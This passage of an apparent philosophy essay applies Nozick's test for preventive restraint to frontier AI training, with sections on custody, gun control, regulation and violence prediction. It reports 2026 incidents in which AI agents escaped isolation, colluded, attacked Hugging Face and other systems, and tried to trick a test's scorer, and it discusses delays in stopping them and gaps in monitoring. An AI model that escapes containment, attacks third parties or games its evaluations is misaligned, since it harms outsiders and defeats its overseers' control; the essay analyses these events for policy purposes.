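Nozick thinks that the first may be unreasonably strong, because some people who remain free may have started off quite rich. He doesn't choose between the others. Under any of them, the people who decide on the restraint share its cost, so they have a reason not to restrain anyone lightly.

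### Custody after the Berlin attack

In December 2016 an attacker drove a lorry into a Christmas market on Breitscheidplatz in Berlin. A few days later, police in Milan shot and killed the suspect, Anis Amri. German politicians then debated whether the state should put other potential terrorists into preventive custody. Just Security's *The Terrorist as a “Potentially Dangerous Person”* describes a fundamental reorientation of the country's anti-terrorism law in the years that followed.

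Matthias Leese, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, used Nozick in 2017 to argue against such custody. He combines Nozick's view that the state has no moral standing of its own with his emphasis on free will, which makes human decisions unpredictable. Leese regards the result as a moral "fail-safe" in debates that usually rely on just war theory or utilitarian calculation.

Nozick's text supports a good part of this. The further-decision test protects a man who admires terrorists but has not decided to attack anyone. But the label "potential terrorist" may also cover a man who has already chosen a target and is hiring a lorry for the attack. Hiring the lorry is a planned prelude, and the police may stop it.

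Unpredictability is a weaker foundation, and Nozick doesn't need it, since he judges the two countries differently even when the odds are equal. If Leese's case relied mainly on unpredictability, each improvement in forecasting would weaken it, but Nozick's would be unaffected.

"Fail-safe" is also a stronger claim than Nozick makes. He set aside the question of catastrophes, which a minister would raise first after an attack. A government determined to detain extremists could also try to use the exception for mechanisms, by claiming that indoctrination has left them unable to make real choices. To resist that claim, Leese would need an account of when someone can no longer choose, and Nozick doesn't provide one.

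### People who fit neither description

American courts have faced the same difficulty. In *Punishment and the Wild Beast of Prey*, Corrado (1996) discusses the case of Foucha, a young man whom Louisiana had charged with aggravated burglary and with illegally firing a gun. Drugs had so affected his mind that he did not know what he was doing, and the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. He later recovered. Doctors would not certify that he was no longer dangerous, partly because he might take drugs and lose control again, so the state kept him in hospital. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that Louisiana could not go on holding him.

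Foucha was sane and could decide to stay off drugs, so he was not a mechanism. But he also differed from the ordinary predicted criminal, because he might do terrible harm without ever deciding to hurt anyone. The test gives a better answer if we apply it to each of his acts separately. Taking the drug would be dangerous in itself, because what happened next might no longer depend on his choices. So on Nozick's principles, if the risk is high enough, others may forbid him to take it and step in if he starts. But they may not lock him up beforehand, because he can still refuse the drug. This result seems right, and we would miss it if we simply divided people into choosers and mechanisms.

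It works less well if Foucha is so addicted that he can barely refuse. Control comes in degrees, and Nozick seems to recognize this when he writes "to the extent that" people are incapable. But restraint is either permissible or not, so somebody has to decide how much incapacity is enough to permit it. Nozick offers no principled threshold here, and he could not find one for risk either.

Being predictable doesn't prove that a person is unable to choose. Most people are at least 99% certain not to rob a relative this week, and nobody concludes that they are unable to. They are predictable because of what they care about. A man who is 99% certain to commit another assault may be predictable for the same kind of reason, in which case his record is no evidence that he can't choose. To show that he can't, the authorities would need to find that he goes on attacking people even when he has strong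 reasons to stop and is trying to.

Some of the laws that Corrado describes don't require anything like this. Several American states passed "sexual predator" laws, which let the state detain an offender after he has finished his prison sentence. The state need not show that he is medically insane, and it may hold him for as long as he is dangerous. Both stages are difficult to defend together on Nozick's view. The prison sentence assumes that the man could have chosen not to commit the crime, but the later detention is legitimate only if he can't choose not to commit the next one. He might have lost the ability in prison, or he might never have had it, in which case it is doubtful that the state should have punished him. Otherwise the authorities are calling him responsible or not depending on whether they want to punish or detain him.

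Corrado shares the intuition that someone who can still choose freely hasn't yet forfeited his right to do so. But he warns that this freedom isn't a self-evident obstacle to detention, because many thoughtful people don't see it as one. He says his own argument isn't conclusive, and he looks for a middle ground where detention is sometimes acceptable. The Supreme Court was much less hesitant in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It held that detaining dangerous defendants before trial was regulation, not punishment, and that the community's safety could outweigh a person's liberty. Corrado points out that nothing in this reasoning limits it to people awaiting trial. Nozick's side constraints forbid weighing one person's liberty against the safety of others in this way.

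Hard determinists would object that everyone is a mechanism. If they are right that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, the exception covers everyone, and the protection for people who have not yet decided covers no one. Nozick can escape this only with a more modest idea of capacity. He could say that a person is able to decide if he understands reasons and changes what he does because of them, whatever ultimately causes his behaviour. The sleepwalker fails this test, but his brother passes it. The man who starts fires might pass on nine nights out of ten, holding back whenever he sees a policeman, and the test leaves open what his neighbours may do about the tenth.

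## Can a training run do harm without a further wrong decision?

Nozick would ask whether a dangerous person must still make a wrong decision before anyone gets hurt. For a frontier developer, the answer depends on how a training run leads to harm, because on some routes the developer has nothing left to decide. Nozick never considered these routes. Extending the further-decision test to them means treating a company as a single agent, as he treated country Y, and counting a break-in to somebody's computers as a border crossing, since it intrudes on their property without their consent.

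Nozick's test protects an act only if it would be harmless supposing the agent were fixed unalterably against doing wrong. More decisions nearly always follow a training run, since somebody has to choose how to test the model, whether staff may use it and when to sell it. That alone doesn't protect the run, because the harm must depend on a wrong decision and not just a later one. A developer with the best intentions would still go on to test its models and sell them. If those steps could do harm even when the developer takes them honestly, the test doesn't protect the run.

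### Harm before release

Adjusting a model's parameters to predict the next word of a text can't hurt anyone by itself, because the computation has little effect outside the data centre. The danger starts when the model begins to act. In later stages of training, and in tests, developers let a model write and run programs, search for information and carry out long tasks. They call a model that works this way an AI agent. It may do things its developer didn't intend, including to other people's computers.

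OpenAI has given three reasons for controlling this stage strictly, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The models have not yet had the safety training and reviews that a public release requires. Researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI put 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids move. During training, the models also take huge numbers of actions that no human reviews individually.

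Suppose such a system breaks into a hospital's records. After starting the run, the developer doesn't have to do anything more for the harm to occur, just as Y doesn't after spinning the roulette wheel. Under the loosest version of the test, others may therefore forbid the run if a break-in is likely enough. Under the middle version, they may forbid the decision to start, provided that starting such a risky run is itself wrong. Under the strictest version, they may only forbid letting the run continue past the last clear point at which the developer could still stop it.

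Somebody at the company will usually have made a mistake, perhaps by leaving a gap in a network or misreading a warning. But such a lapse is like the tiger's owner forgetting to shut the gate, and on the narrow reading of "wrong decision" it doesn't count as one.

Deliberately cutting safeguards to save money is harder to classify. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work used. A developer that switched off monitoring to save this money would resemble the owner who knows that the lock is broken. If that counts as a wrong decision, the test protects a run that would be dangerous only if someone behaved wrongly, but not one that would be dangerous even if everyone were careful. This is less perverse than it sounds, because good behavior cannot make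 the second run safe.

### Honest and wrongful release

Between research and public release, OpenAI's staff use a model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk and requires a safety review before each new stage. So the developer makes several further decisions, and whether any of them is wrong depends largely on what it knows at the time.

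Suppose that tests show a model readily helping people to attack power stations, and the developer releases it anyway to beat a rival. The release is a major decision to do wrong, and the run would have been harmless without it. Others may therefore forbid the release, but they could not have forbidden the run on this ground, even if everyone expected the developer to give in to temptation. If the developer had resolved beforehand to release the model whatever the tests showed, the run was a planned prelude, and on the loosest version others could have stopped it at the start. An ordinary product announcement isn't a resolution of this kind, since a plan to release a model if it proves safe contains no wrong decision.

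Suppose that safety tests find nothing, the developer releases the model in good faith, and thousands of people suffer as a result. A developer who could never choose to do wrong would have released it too. The training run was therefore never harmless in the sense that Nozick's argument requires, and others could have forbidden it if this outcome was likely enough. Nozick might reply that they should wait and forbid the release, since the run alone would have hurt nobody. Waiting is less intrusive, and it lets the authorities learn from tests of the finished model. But it works only if the release is the first dangerous step, and a system that can act outside its bounds during training may do damage before then.

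It is also unclear who the "same agent" is. The engineers who started the run may have left before a new board decides to release the model. Nozick counts a country as one agent even when its government changes, so presumably a company can be one too. But he also holds that a group has no rights beyond those its members bring to it (p. 89). If only the members matter, a later board's wrongful release is partly someone else's wrong, and the engineers are more like people who make it easier for strangers to commit a crime.

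### Alarm plans and dynamite

Nozick's example of such people is someone who publishes a bank's alarm plans, which is also his closest case to a developer whose model outsiders misuse. He left open whether the test should protect the publisher, but he thought the clearest candidates for prohibition were acts that could have no purpose except to help wrongdoers. He wondered whether any such acts exist, since one can always imagine an eccentric with odd but legitimate reasons for them (p. 128).

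Most users of a general-purpose model want help with letters, lessons or computer code, so releasing it is more like publishing a textbook of electrical engineering with a chapter on alarms. But a capable model may do much of the skilled work that a robber who has read the textbook must still do himself, which makes misuse more likely. Nozick's test, however, doesn't forbid an act merely because it makes a wrong decision more likely, so someone who thinks releasing the model is worse than publishing the textbook needs another reason.

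Control is a better test. Nozick asks whether "the thrust toward wrong already has been made" and is out of the person's hands (p. 129). A developer that sells a useful product makes no thrust toward wrong, unlike the man who talks his friend into a robbery, but its control over what happens next depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can refuse a request or close an account, and knowingly continuing to help a criminal would be a further wrong decision of its own. If it publishes the parameters, it can't recall the copies. Its responsibility then depends on whether strangers' later choices absolve it, and Nozick denied that such choices always do.

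None of this gives much ground for stopping the run. If a developer would be wrong to release a model to people who will misuse it, the release is a further wrong decision, and the test protects the run. If the release wouldn't be wrong, because those people are responsible for their own crimes, it is hard to see how training the model could be wrong. The exception is a developer that honestly misjudges what people will do with its model, which is another case of a mistaken release.

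Theft differs because the developer never decides to release the model. Suppose a quarry owner who would never hurt anybody keeps dynamite in a shed, and a gang might steal it. He can't claim that the harm depends on a later wrong decision of *his*. Nozick notes that an agent's act may still count as the one that did the harm even if the harm also required other people's actions, as when soldiers obey a commander (p. 127). But soldiers do what their commander wants, whereas thieves act against the quarry owner's wishes. Most people would blame him if he had left the shed open, but only the gang if it had blown off a good steel door. By the same reasoning, the danger of theft could justify forbidding careless storage of a model. It would justify forbidding the training run only if the developer could not secure the model against theft and the thief's decision did not shield the developer.

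### A developer that grows stronger

Like country Y when it buys tanks, a company whose models can break into most computer systems becomes better able to rob or coerce people. OpenAI said in August 2026 that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a threshold of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. If people fear only that a company will one day choose to use such a model against them, all three versions of the test forbid them to interfere, even if the chance that it will is one in two. The company can also give respectable reasons for its growth, including the defence of its customers' computers. The people who fear it may be too weak to resist by the time it does anything wrong, and Nozick said only that it is "not absurd" to make them wait.

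But tanks don't move until somebody orders them to. If a model might act without orders, its developer is like a Y whose tanks sometimes start by themselves, and X may respond to that even if Y is peaceful. A model's power therefore matters to the test because a stronger model would do more damage if it got out of control, not because the developer could decide to abuse it. OpenAI made a similar point in August, when it warned that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

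The three versions of the test let other people forbid different things on each route:

| Route to harm | Decision between run and harm | Loosest version | Middle version | Strictest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System acts outside its bounds | None, or a lapse | The run, if risky enough | Starting the run, if that is wrong | Going on past the last chance to halt |
| Honest release of a dangerous model | Developer's, mistaken | The release and perhaps the run, if risky enough | The release, if taking the risk is wrong | Making such a release irreversible |
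| Wrongful release | Developer's, wrong | The release, or a run planned as its prelude | The release | Making the release irreversible |
| Misuse | Outsider's, wrong | The misuse; Nozick leaves helping it open | The misuse | The outsider's last chance to turn back |
| Theft | Thief's, wrong | The theft, and reckless storage | The thief's last wrong decision | The thief's last chance to turn back |
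| Abuse of new power | Developer's, wrong | The abuse, once the developer has decided on it | The abuse | The developer's last chance to turn back |

### The incidents of 2026

Several systems acted outside their bounds in 2026. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents did during a July test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

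OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had not told the agents to target Hugging Face. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. So a border crossing occurred against a company that had no part in the test, although nobody had released, misused or stolen a model.

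Whether the harm occurred without a *further* decision depends on which act someone wants to forbid. OpenAI first trained the model, then tested it with reduced safeguards to measure the full danger. If someone wants to forbid such tests, they can say that the harm needed no later decision. But someone who wants to forbid the training has to admit that the decision to run the test came afterwards, and show that it was a mistake rather than a wrong. Training and testing were hard to separate in this case because, as Greenblatt notes, OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

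The known failures look more like mistakes than decisions to do wrong. OpenAI had a respectable reason for reducing the safeguards, and expected the agents' isolation to hold. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it thought riskiest. A critic might call some of this reckless. The outside investigation can't settle whether it was, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards.

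The year's other cases involved different decision-makers. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In July an Anthropic model attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it with safeguards off, though the institute reported that no harm resulted. The institute's decision to run the test came between the training and the attack, and that decision too was at worst a mistake. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

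The clearest case from a training run came on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. In its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, the company had assumed that this could not happen, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused the training and evaluation of all its most capable models. 日本時事新聞 dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

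Sending questions to a chatbot hardly crosses anybody's border, so the incident is evidence that isolation can fail but only weak evidence that serious harm will follow. A critic might say that OpenAI was wrong to resume, because it had known since July that its models could get out. But the company had spent the weeks in between strengthening its isolation and monitoring, and had stopped one kind of training for two of those weeks. If a model gets out again despite such precautions, that is a mistake rather than a decision to let it out.

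Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. OpenAI therefore can't argue that nobody could have foreseen such problems, and outsiders have better evidence for treating its training runs as dangerous in themselves. But foreseeing a risk isn't the same as deciding to do wrong, since drivers know they might cause an accident and aren't wrongdoers just for driving.

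### When the system itself seems to decide

A developer might object that there was a further wrong decision in July, made by the AI agents. Some of them seem to have considered what they were doing. In a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, readers pointed to one agent that judged the attack malicious and took no part in it. Another had helped to start the attack but vetoed a plan that involved manipulating people. Perhaps a system's choice comes between its developer and the break-in, just as a burglar's choice comes between a locksmith's lesson and a burglary.

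If the system is only a mechanism, the objection fails. The developer set it going and so brought about what it does, just as Y brought about the damage from the wheel. This is true even if the mechanism is complicated or nobody could predict its behaviour. Nozick's weapon from the laboratory may also work by chance, and Y is still responsible for using it.

Suppose instead that the system is an agent. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a fairly undemanding idea of agency. The systems that worry them pursue high-level goals by carrying out complex plans over long periods, and need not be conscious or be persons in any deep sense. Such an agent could also meet the modest standard of understanding reasons and acting on them at least some of the time, and the one that stayed out of the attack may have met it.

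Even so, the further-decision test protects only the agent who has the choice to make, because that agent has not yet done wrong and may never do so. If an AI system really can choose, then perhaps *it* has a claim against people who would restrain it on a mere prediction. The developer can't use that claim to protect itself, just as a general can't avoid blame for an invasion by pointing out that each of his soldiers could have refused.

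Unlike the general, who wanted the invasion, OpenAI didn't want the attack, so parents might be a closer comparison. Nobody punishes them for a crime their grown-up child commits. But parents have only a loose influence on a child's character, and at some point they have to let the child go. A developer shapes its system's dispositions over a very large number of training steps, decides what the system may reach, and can copy, retrain or delete it. The developer is also the only party the law can hold responsible. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI systems today are the property of the companies that make them, have no legal rights or duties, and are subject to the decisions of the companies' leaders in essentially everything. A system without duties can't commit a legal wrong. If the system's choice cleared the developer, nobody would be answerable for the break-in at Hugging Face.

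Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations already can, because they think that systems with something to gain from trade would have less reason to fight us. They also regard these rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on the systems. A system could then own money, owe compensation and do wrong in its own name, which would make it more plausible that its choice came between the developer and the harm. But the developer would have to make a major concession to use this defence. It could no longer treat the system as simply its property, since it can't consistently claim the right to delete the system as property and also plead that the system was a free agent.

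The defence would also remain incomplete. Nozick says that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so a system could be fully responsible for an attack while its developer was responsible too. One reason for not restraining an agent that can choose is that other people can warn it, bargain with it or threaten it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that threats would work well under present law, because a system whose goals conflict with its owner's already expects the owner to switch it off or reprogram it, and a further penalty would add little. For now, an AI system's choice seems a poor reason to exempt the training run that produced it.

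### Does an off switch keep the last clear point open?

The developer's decision not to stop a run might also come between the run and its harm. A training run can last for months, and staff can usually end it. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A developer with such a switch could argue that it has never passed the last clear point at which it could turn back. If that is right, then on the strictest version of the test, outsiders could forbid the developer only from ignoring an alarm, not from starting a run.

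However, the 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the run, and the longest delays come before that. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that, in the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got through. A member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Even if somebody had used a working 35-second switch as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have been online for more than 15 minutes.

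OpenAI's rules of August 2026 allow for a longer wait. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they should pause the work. An hour and 35 seconds could therefore pass without anyone breaking a rule, and the switch would account for about 1% of that time. A halt at that point might still help. In July the agents took up to four hours to work out a general way of cheating on their test, so stopping them within an hour could have prevented much of what followed.

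A point counts as the last *clear* one only if somebody can recognize it. If the monitoring misses an attack, the last chance to stop it passes without anyone deciding anything, so the harm doesn't result from a further wrong decision. For harms that happen too quickly or quietly for staff to catch, the last clear point may be the moment before the run starts, and then even the strictest version would let others forbid the start. The switch also covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it wouldn't stop a stolen copy of the model running on somebody else's.

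Nozick's own example also counts against the developer. X may attack during the countdown even though Y could still call it off. Y intends to use its weapon, whereas a developer intends to stop if anything goes wrong, so the developer is more like a man who lights a bonfire beside a row of thatched cottages and stands by with a hose. The hose makes the fire less dangerous, perhaps enough that the neighbours must put up with it. But if a cottage burns anyway, that isn't the result of a new wrong decision unless he saw the roof catch and chose to do nothing. Similarly, an off switch should count as reducing the risk of a training run, but the remaining risk should still be considered.

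A pause is different from a switch that nobody has used, because restarting takes a new decision. When OpenAI restarted its training in October, it had new information, and outsiders who thought the restart too risky could object to that decision separately. OpenAI had already moved some way towards treating every continuation as a new decision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks for a score.

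### One per cent now and four per cent later

Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone agrees on the risks of a planned training run. There is a 1% chance that the system will do serious harm during the run, although the developer behaves well. There is a 4% chance that the run will end safely but the developer will then wrongfully release the model, causing the same amount of harm. These outcomes cannot both happen, so the total chance of harm is 5%.

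On Nozick's test, only the 1% can count as a reason to forbid the run, whereas someone who cared only about the total would treat this like any other 5% risk. Suppose that people may forbid a harm of this size when its probability reaches 2%. The 1% is below that limit, even though the total is well above it, so they must let the run go ahead and forbid the wrongful release when it comes. If the limit were 0.5%, the 1% alone would be enough for them to forbid the run. Nozick gives no general limit, but he lets X defend itself against a 2.5% chance of the damage of a war. He doesn't present that as the lowest chance that would justify defense, so a 1% chance of a comparable disaster might well be enough.

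How much of the 4% counts depends on what lies behind it. On the loosest version of the test, the figures would be:

| What lies behind the 4% | Risk that counts against the run |
|---|---:|
| A wrong decision that the developer has not yet made | 1% |
| Half a chance of wrongdoing, half a chance of honest error | 3% |
| A decision, already made, to release the model whatever the tests show | 5% |

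In the middle row, people might do better to wait and examine the finished model, if that would expose the error before release. The last row has the same difficulty as Ruth's bet about the whisky. Outsiders see the same computers and training run whether the developer has already made up its mind or will only be tempted later, so they would need evidence of its plans before counting the full 5%.

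This way of counting can also reward the developer for working on the smaller danger. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, and better isolation cuts the risk during the run from 1% to 0.2%. The run is now permissible, although the total chance of harm has fallen only from 5% to 4.2%. If the developer had instead become trustworthy enough to eliminate the 4% chance of a wrongful release, the total would have fallen to 1%, but others could still have forbidden the run.

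## How does building AI differ from being a dangerous person?

A government that forbids a training run does much less to the developer than a court does to a man it confines as dangerous. Nozick's list of preventive restraints includes laws about objects, which weakens an objection that a supporter of pre-emptive limits might base on this difference, that his argument protects people and doesn't apply to companies that build machines. Only some of the differences between the two cases matter morally.

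### Having a trait and doing something

A man in preventive detention is held because of how experts assessed his age, record and temper, which he can't simply choose to change. A developer faces force only if it starts a training run that the law forbids, so it can avoid force by not starting one. The best argument for the further-decision test was that it leaves people in control of whether others may use force against them. A ban on an activity also leaves them in control, if they know about it beforehand. The argument is therefore strong against detention but much weaker against a limit on training.

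However, traits and acts aren't always easy to separate. Allen and Laudan (2011), in *Deadly Dilemmas III*, defend preventive detention partly by showing how much of the law already works similarly. Many crimes require no harm, and some require no intention to do any. Legislators forbid such acts partly because they think anyone who commits one is likely to do dangerous things again. A ban on acts can therefore be a way of finding dangerous people. A state could even turn a trait into an act by forbidding a particular man to leave his house. He could then choose to avoid prison, but only by staying confined at home.

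A ban on leaving the house keeps a dangerous man away from other people but leaves him just as dangerous. A large training run, by contrast, may produce something dangerous that would not otherwise exist, so a developer that gives up the run prevents the danger from arising, at least until a rival trains a similar model.

### One activity or nearly all of them

A developer under a training limit can still sell its existing models, train smaller ones and do other research, and its employees aren't confined. Compensating it would cost the public far less than compensating people for detention, where the only adequate compensation Nozick could imagine was housing them in a resort. An early version of his principle of compensation covered only types of action that people generally do and that play an important role in their lives, such as driving (p. 81). He meant it to exclude people who play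 Russian roulette on others without their consent. Hardly anyone trains frontier models, so a developer would probably receive nothing under that version. Under the final version, it would receive compensation only if the limit left it at a disadvantage compared with people in a normal situation. That might be true of a start-up that had borrowed heavily for a single large run, but it is hard to believe of a company with millions of customers.

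A restraint isn't legitimate just because its burden is light. If the feared harm depends on a wrong decision that the person has not yet made, the further-decision test rules out both imprisonment and a required weekly visit to an official.

People who don't accept the test will think the severity of the restriction matters more. Most of us would accept weaker evidence for taking away a man's driving licence than for locking him up for ten years, because a mistake would harm him less. This is a good reason to think that evidence that would never justify detention could justify government limits on AI training.

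### Companies and their warnings

Nozick based side constraints on the fact that each person has only one life. A company has no such life. If it closes, its owners lose money and its staff lose their jobs, but nobody has sacrificed a person for the good of others. This doesn't mean a government may treat companies however it likes. If a group has only the rights that its members bring to it (p. 89), it presumably has all of those rights, and engineers don't lose theirs by working together.

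Limited liability is a more important difference. A person who injures someone may have to pay with everything he owns, but shareholders usually risk only what they paid for their shares. They can profit from a risky training run while other people bear most of the possible loss. Two of Nozick's three ways of treating risky acts permit the act if the agent pays compensation, so they fail if the agent can't pay.

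A developer may also warn the public that its own work is dangerous. OpenAI rated its two Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its tests support that rating. The nearest equivalent among dangerous people is a man who tells his doctor he is afraid he will kill his brother. He hasn't decided to do it, and he may be asking for help to avoid it. A developer's warning isn't a decision to do wrong either, so it can't by itself make a training run a planned prelude to wrongdoing.

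However, a developer usually knows more about its models than anyone else, and if it goes ahead after warning that they are dangerous, it can't plead ignorance later. Nozick's rule about ascertaining a condition from the best feasible position (pp. 106–107) was about punishment, but it seems to fit a developer that says its next model will be safe only if it is successfully isolated.

Outsiders should be careful about treating such warnings as confessions. A company might exaggerate, because a model too powerful to release sounds worth paying for. It might also stop giving warnings if every warning led to new restrictions.

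### Harm that nobody could pay for

If a dangerous man kills someone, the victim's family may still receive compensation, and a court can punish the killer. The worst disasters that people fear from AI could leave no family to compensate, no court to punish anyone and no company to pay. Even a smaller disaster could cause more damage than a developer could pay for. If a company is worth $50 billion, its shareholders lose no more from a disaster that costs $10 trillion than from one that costs $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to avoid the larger one.

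Nobody could compensate the victims of the worst harms that AI training might cause, which is a strong reason to prohibit the riskiest runs instead of charging for the damage afterwards. This difficulty doesn't completely separate developers from dangerous people, since nobody can compensate a murder victim either. Under the further-decision test, the size of the harm matters only when a run could do harm without a further wrong decision. In that case, a small chance of an enormous harm may justify a ban.

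### The gun-control reply

A gun law is much like a cap on AI training. Both restrict an object and leave people free to do almost everything else, and anyone can obey them. Yet Nozick counts gun control laws as preventive restraint (p. 142), and his definition depends on a restriction's purpose, regardless of whether it targets people or objects. A supporter of training limits therefore can't avoid his argument just by saying that the law targets acts or machines.

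Nozick doesn't explain why gun laws belong on the list, but his reason is easy to reconstruct. A rifle in a cupboard normally hurts nobody until someone decides to fire it. If the owner would never fire it, a ban takes a harmless rifle from him because of a decision he hasn't made. The further-decision test rules out such a ban, no matter how often other owners commit murder.

Huemer, in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, argues that people have a weighty right to own firearms, but one that sufficiently serious harms could override. A ban would be permissible only if the harms of private ownership were at least several times greater than the benefits, and he thinks they are probably smaller. A developer could similarly claim that the benefits of training a model outweigh the harms, since a model that can attack computers can also help to defend them. If Huemer's standard applied, a modest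 chance of catastrophe might justify a limit, but an increase in ordinary fraud probably wouldn't.

The gun-control reply is strongest against limits meant to stop a developer from abusing its own model in the future, and weaker against limits meant to prevent accidents. Suppose a certain kind of rifle sometimes fires by itself and can shoot through walls. The neighbours may forbid it if the risk is high enough, because the gun can hurt someone without the owner deciding anything. A training run may be dangerous in either way, and a single law could guard against both dangers, but only the danger of accidents would count in the law's favour.

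### Regulating the model or the company

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a law on AI should apply to particular models, the uses people make of them, or the companies that build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends making the company the main target. Its sample wording, which uses $1 billion as an illustrative threshold, would cover any developer that spent more than that on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

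Their main reason is that some of the danger doesn't come from any model's features. A company might guard a powerful technique so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a weak model could contain secret information about biological weapons that a very capable agent lacks. A rule based on examining each model separately could miss the combination.

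Ball and Ramakrishnan think that regulating AI is more like regulating banks than drugs, because an AI developer keeps changing its systems and has to go on protecting them. Once a manufacturer has shipped a pill, nothing it does later will usually make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators watch the bank. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports their view. Apollo, which tests AI systems for safety, points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.

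The case for regulating models is that they are easier to identify in advance. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* defends training compute as a measure that is fairly easy to verify and correlates with capability, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is becoming a worse guide. They also reject applying the law only to models with known dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for those properties, or not to disclose them. A company already covered because of its spending has less to lose by investigating.

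Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two main objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to much smaller companies, a law covering only the largest would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, and that strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

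The proposal would make regulation more like the restraint of Nozick's dangerous person. The government would single out a company before it had done anything wrong, then watch its conduct as a whole. A duty to report regularly to the government resembles the weekly visit to an official. But spending $1 billion is something a company does, and it can leave the category by spending less, whereas a man can't get rid of his record. As with guns, Nozick could more easily accept duties that guard against accidents than those that guard against the company's own future wrongdoing.

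Regulating companies also partly solves Rabinowitz's problem of the factories, since it lets the authorities add up all of one developer's risks. It doesn't help if the danger comes from ten companies whose risks are each small enough to tolerate. A body with authority over the whole industry could address that. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, accepts that the risks from frontier models are real, although it thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

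### How well can experts predict violence?

The authorities also need evidence that a person or a training run is dangerous. For people, they often use a risk assessment instrument, which is usually a list of factors such as age, previous violence and drug use. An assessor scores the person on each factor and places him in a category such as low, moderate or high risk. Researchers check an instrument by following the people assessed with it, often for several years, and counting how many reoffend.

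*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis in the BMJ, combined 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries. In the typical sample, 41% of those whom a violence instrument rated as moderate or high risk went on to offend violently. If a court had detained everyone in those categories, about 59 of every 100 detainees would have been people who would not have offended violently. The instruments were better at identifying safe people, since 91% of those rated low risk did not offend violently. The researchers concluded that the evidence did not support using such instruments alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

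Newer instruments still have this problem. In a 2016 study in The Lancet Psychiatry, Fazel and another group of colleagues used records of 47,326 released Swedish prisoners to build and test a 14-item tool. It identified 76% of those who reoffended violently within a year. But only 21% of the people it flagged did so, so almost four in five were false positives over that period. Over two years, the proportion of flagged people who reoffended violently rose to 37%, partly because people had more time to reoffend.

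Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 studies of 11 tools. They judged the tools by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool would get 1. In the larger independent studies, the tools scored between 0.57 and 0.75. Most studies did not report the rate of false positives.

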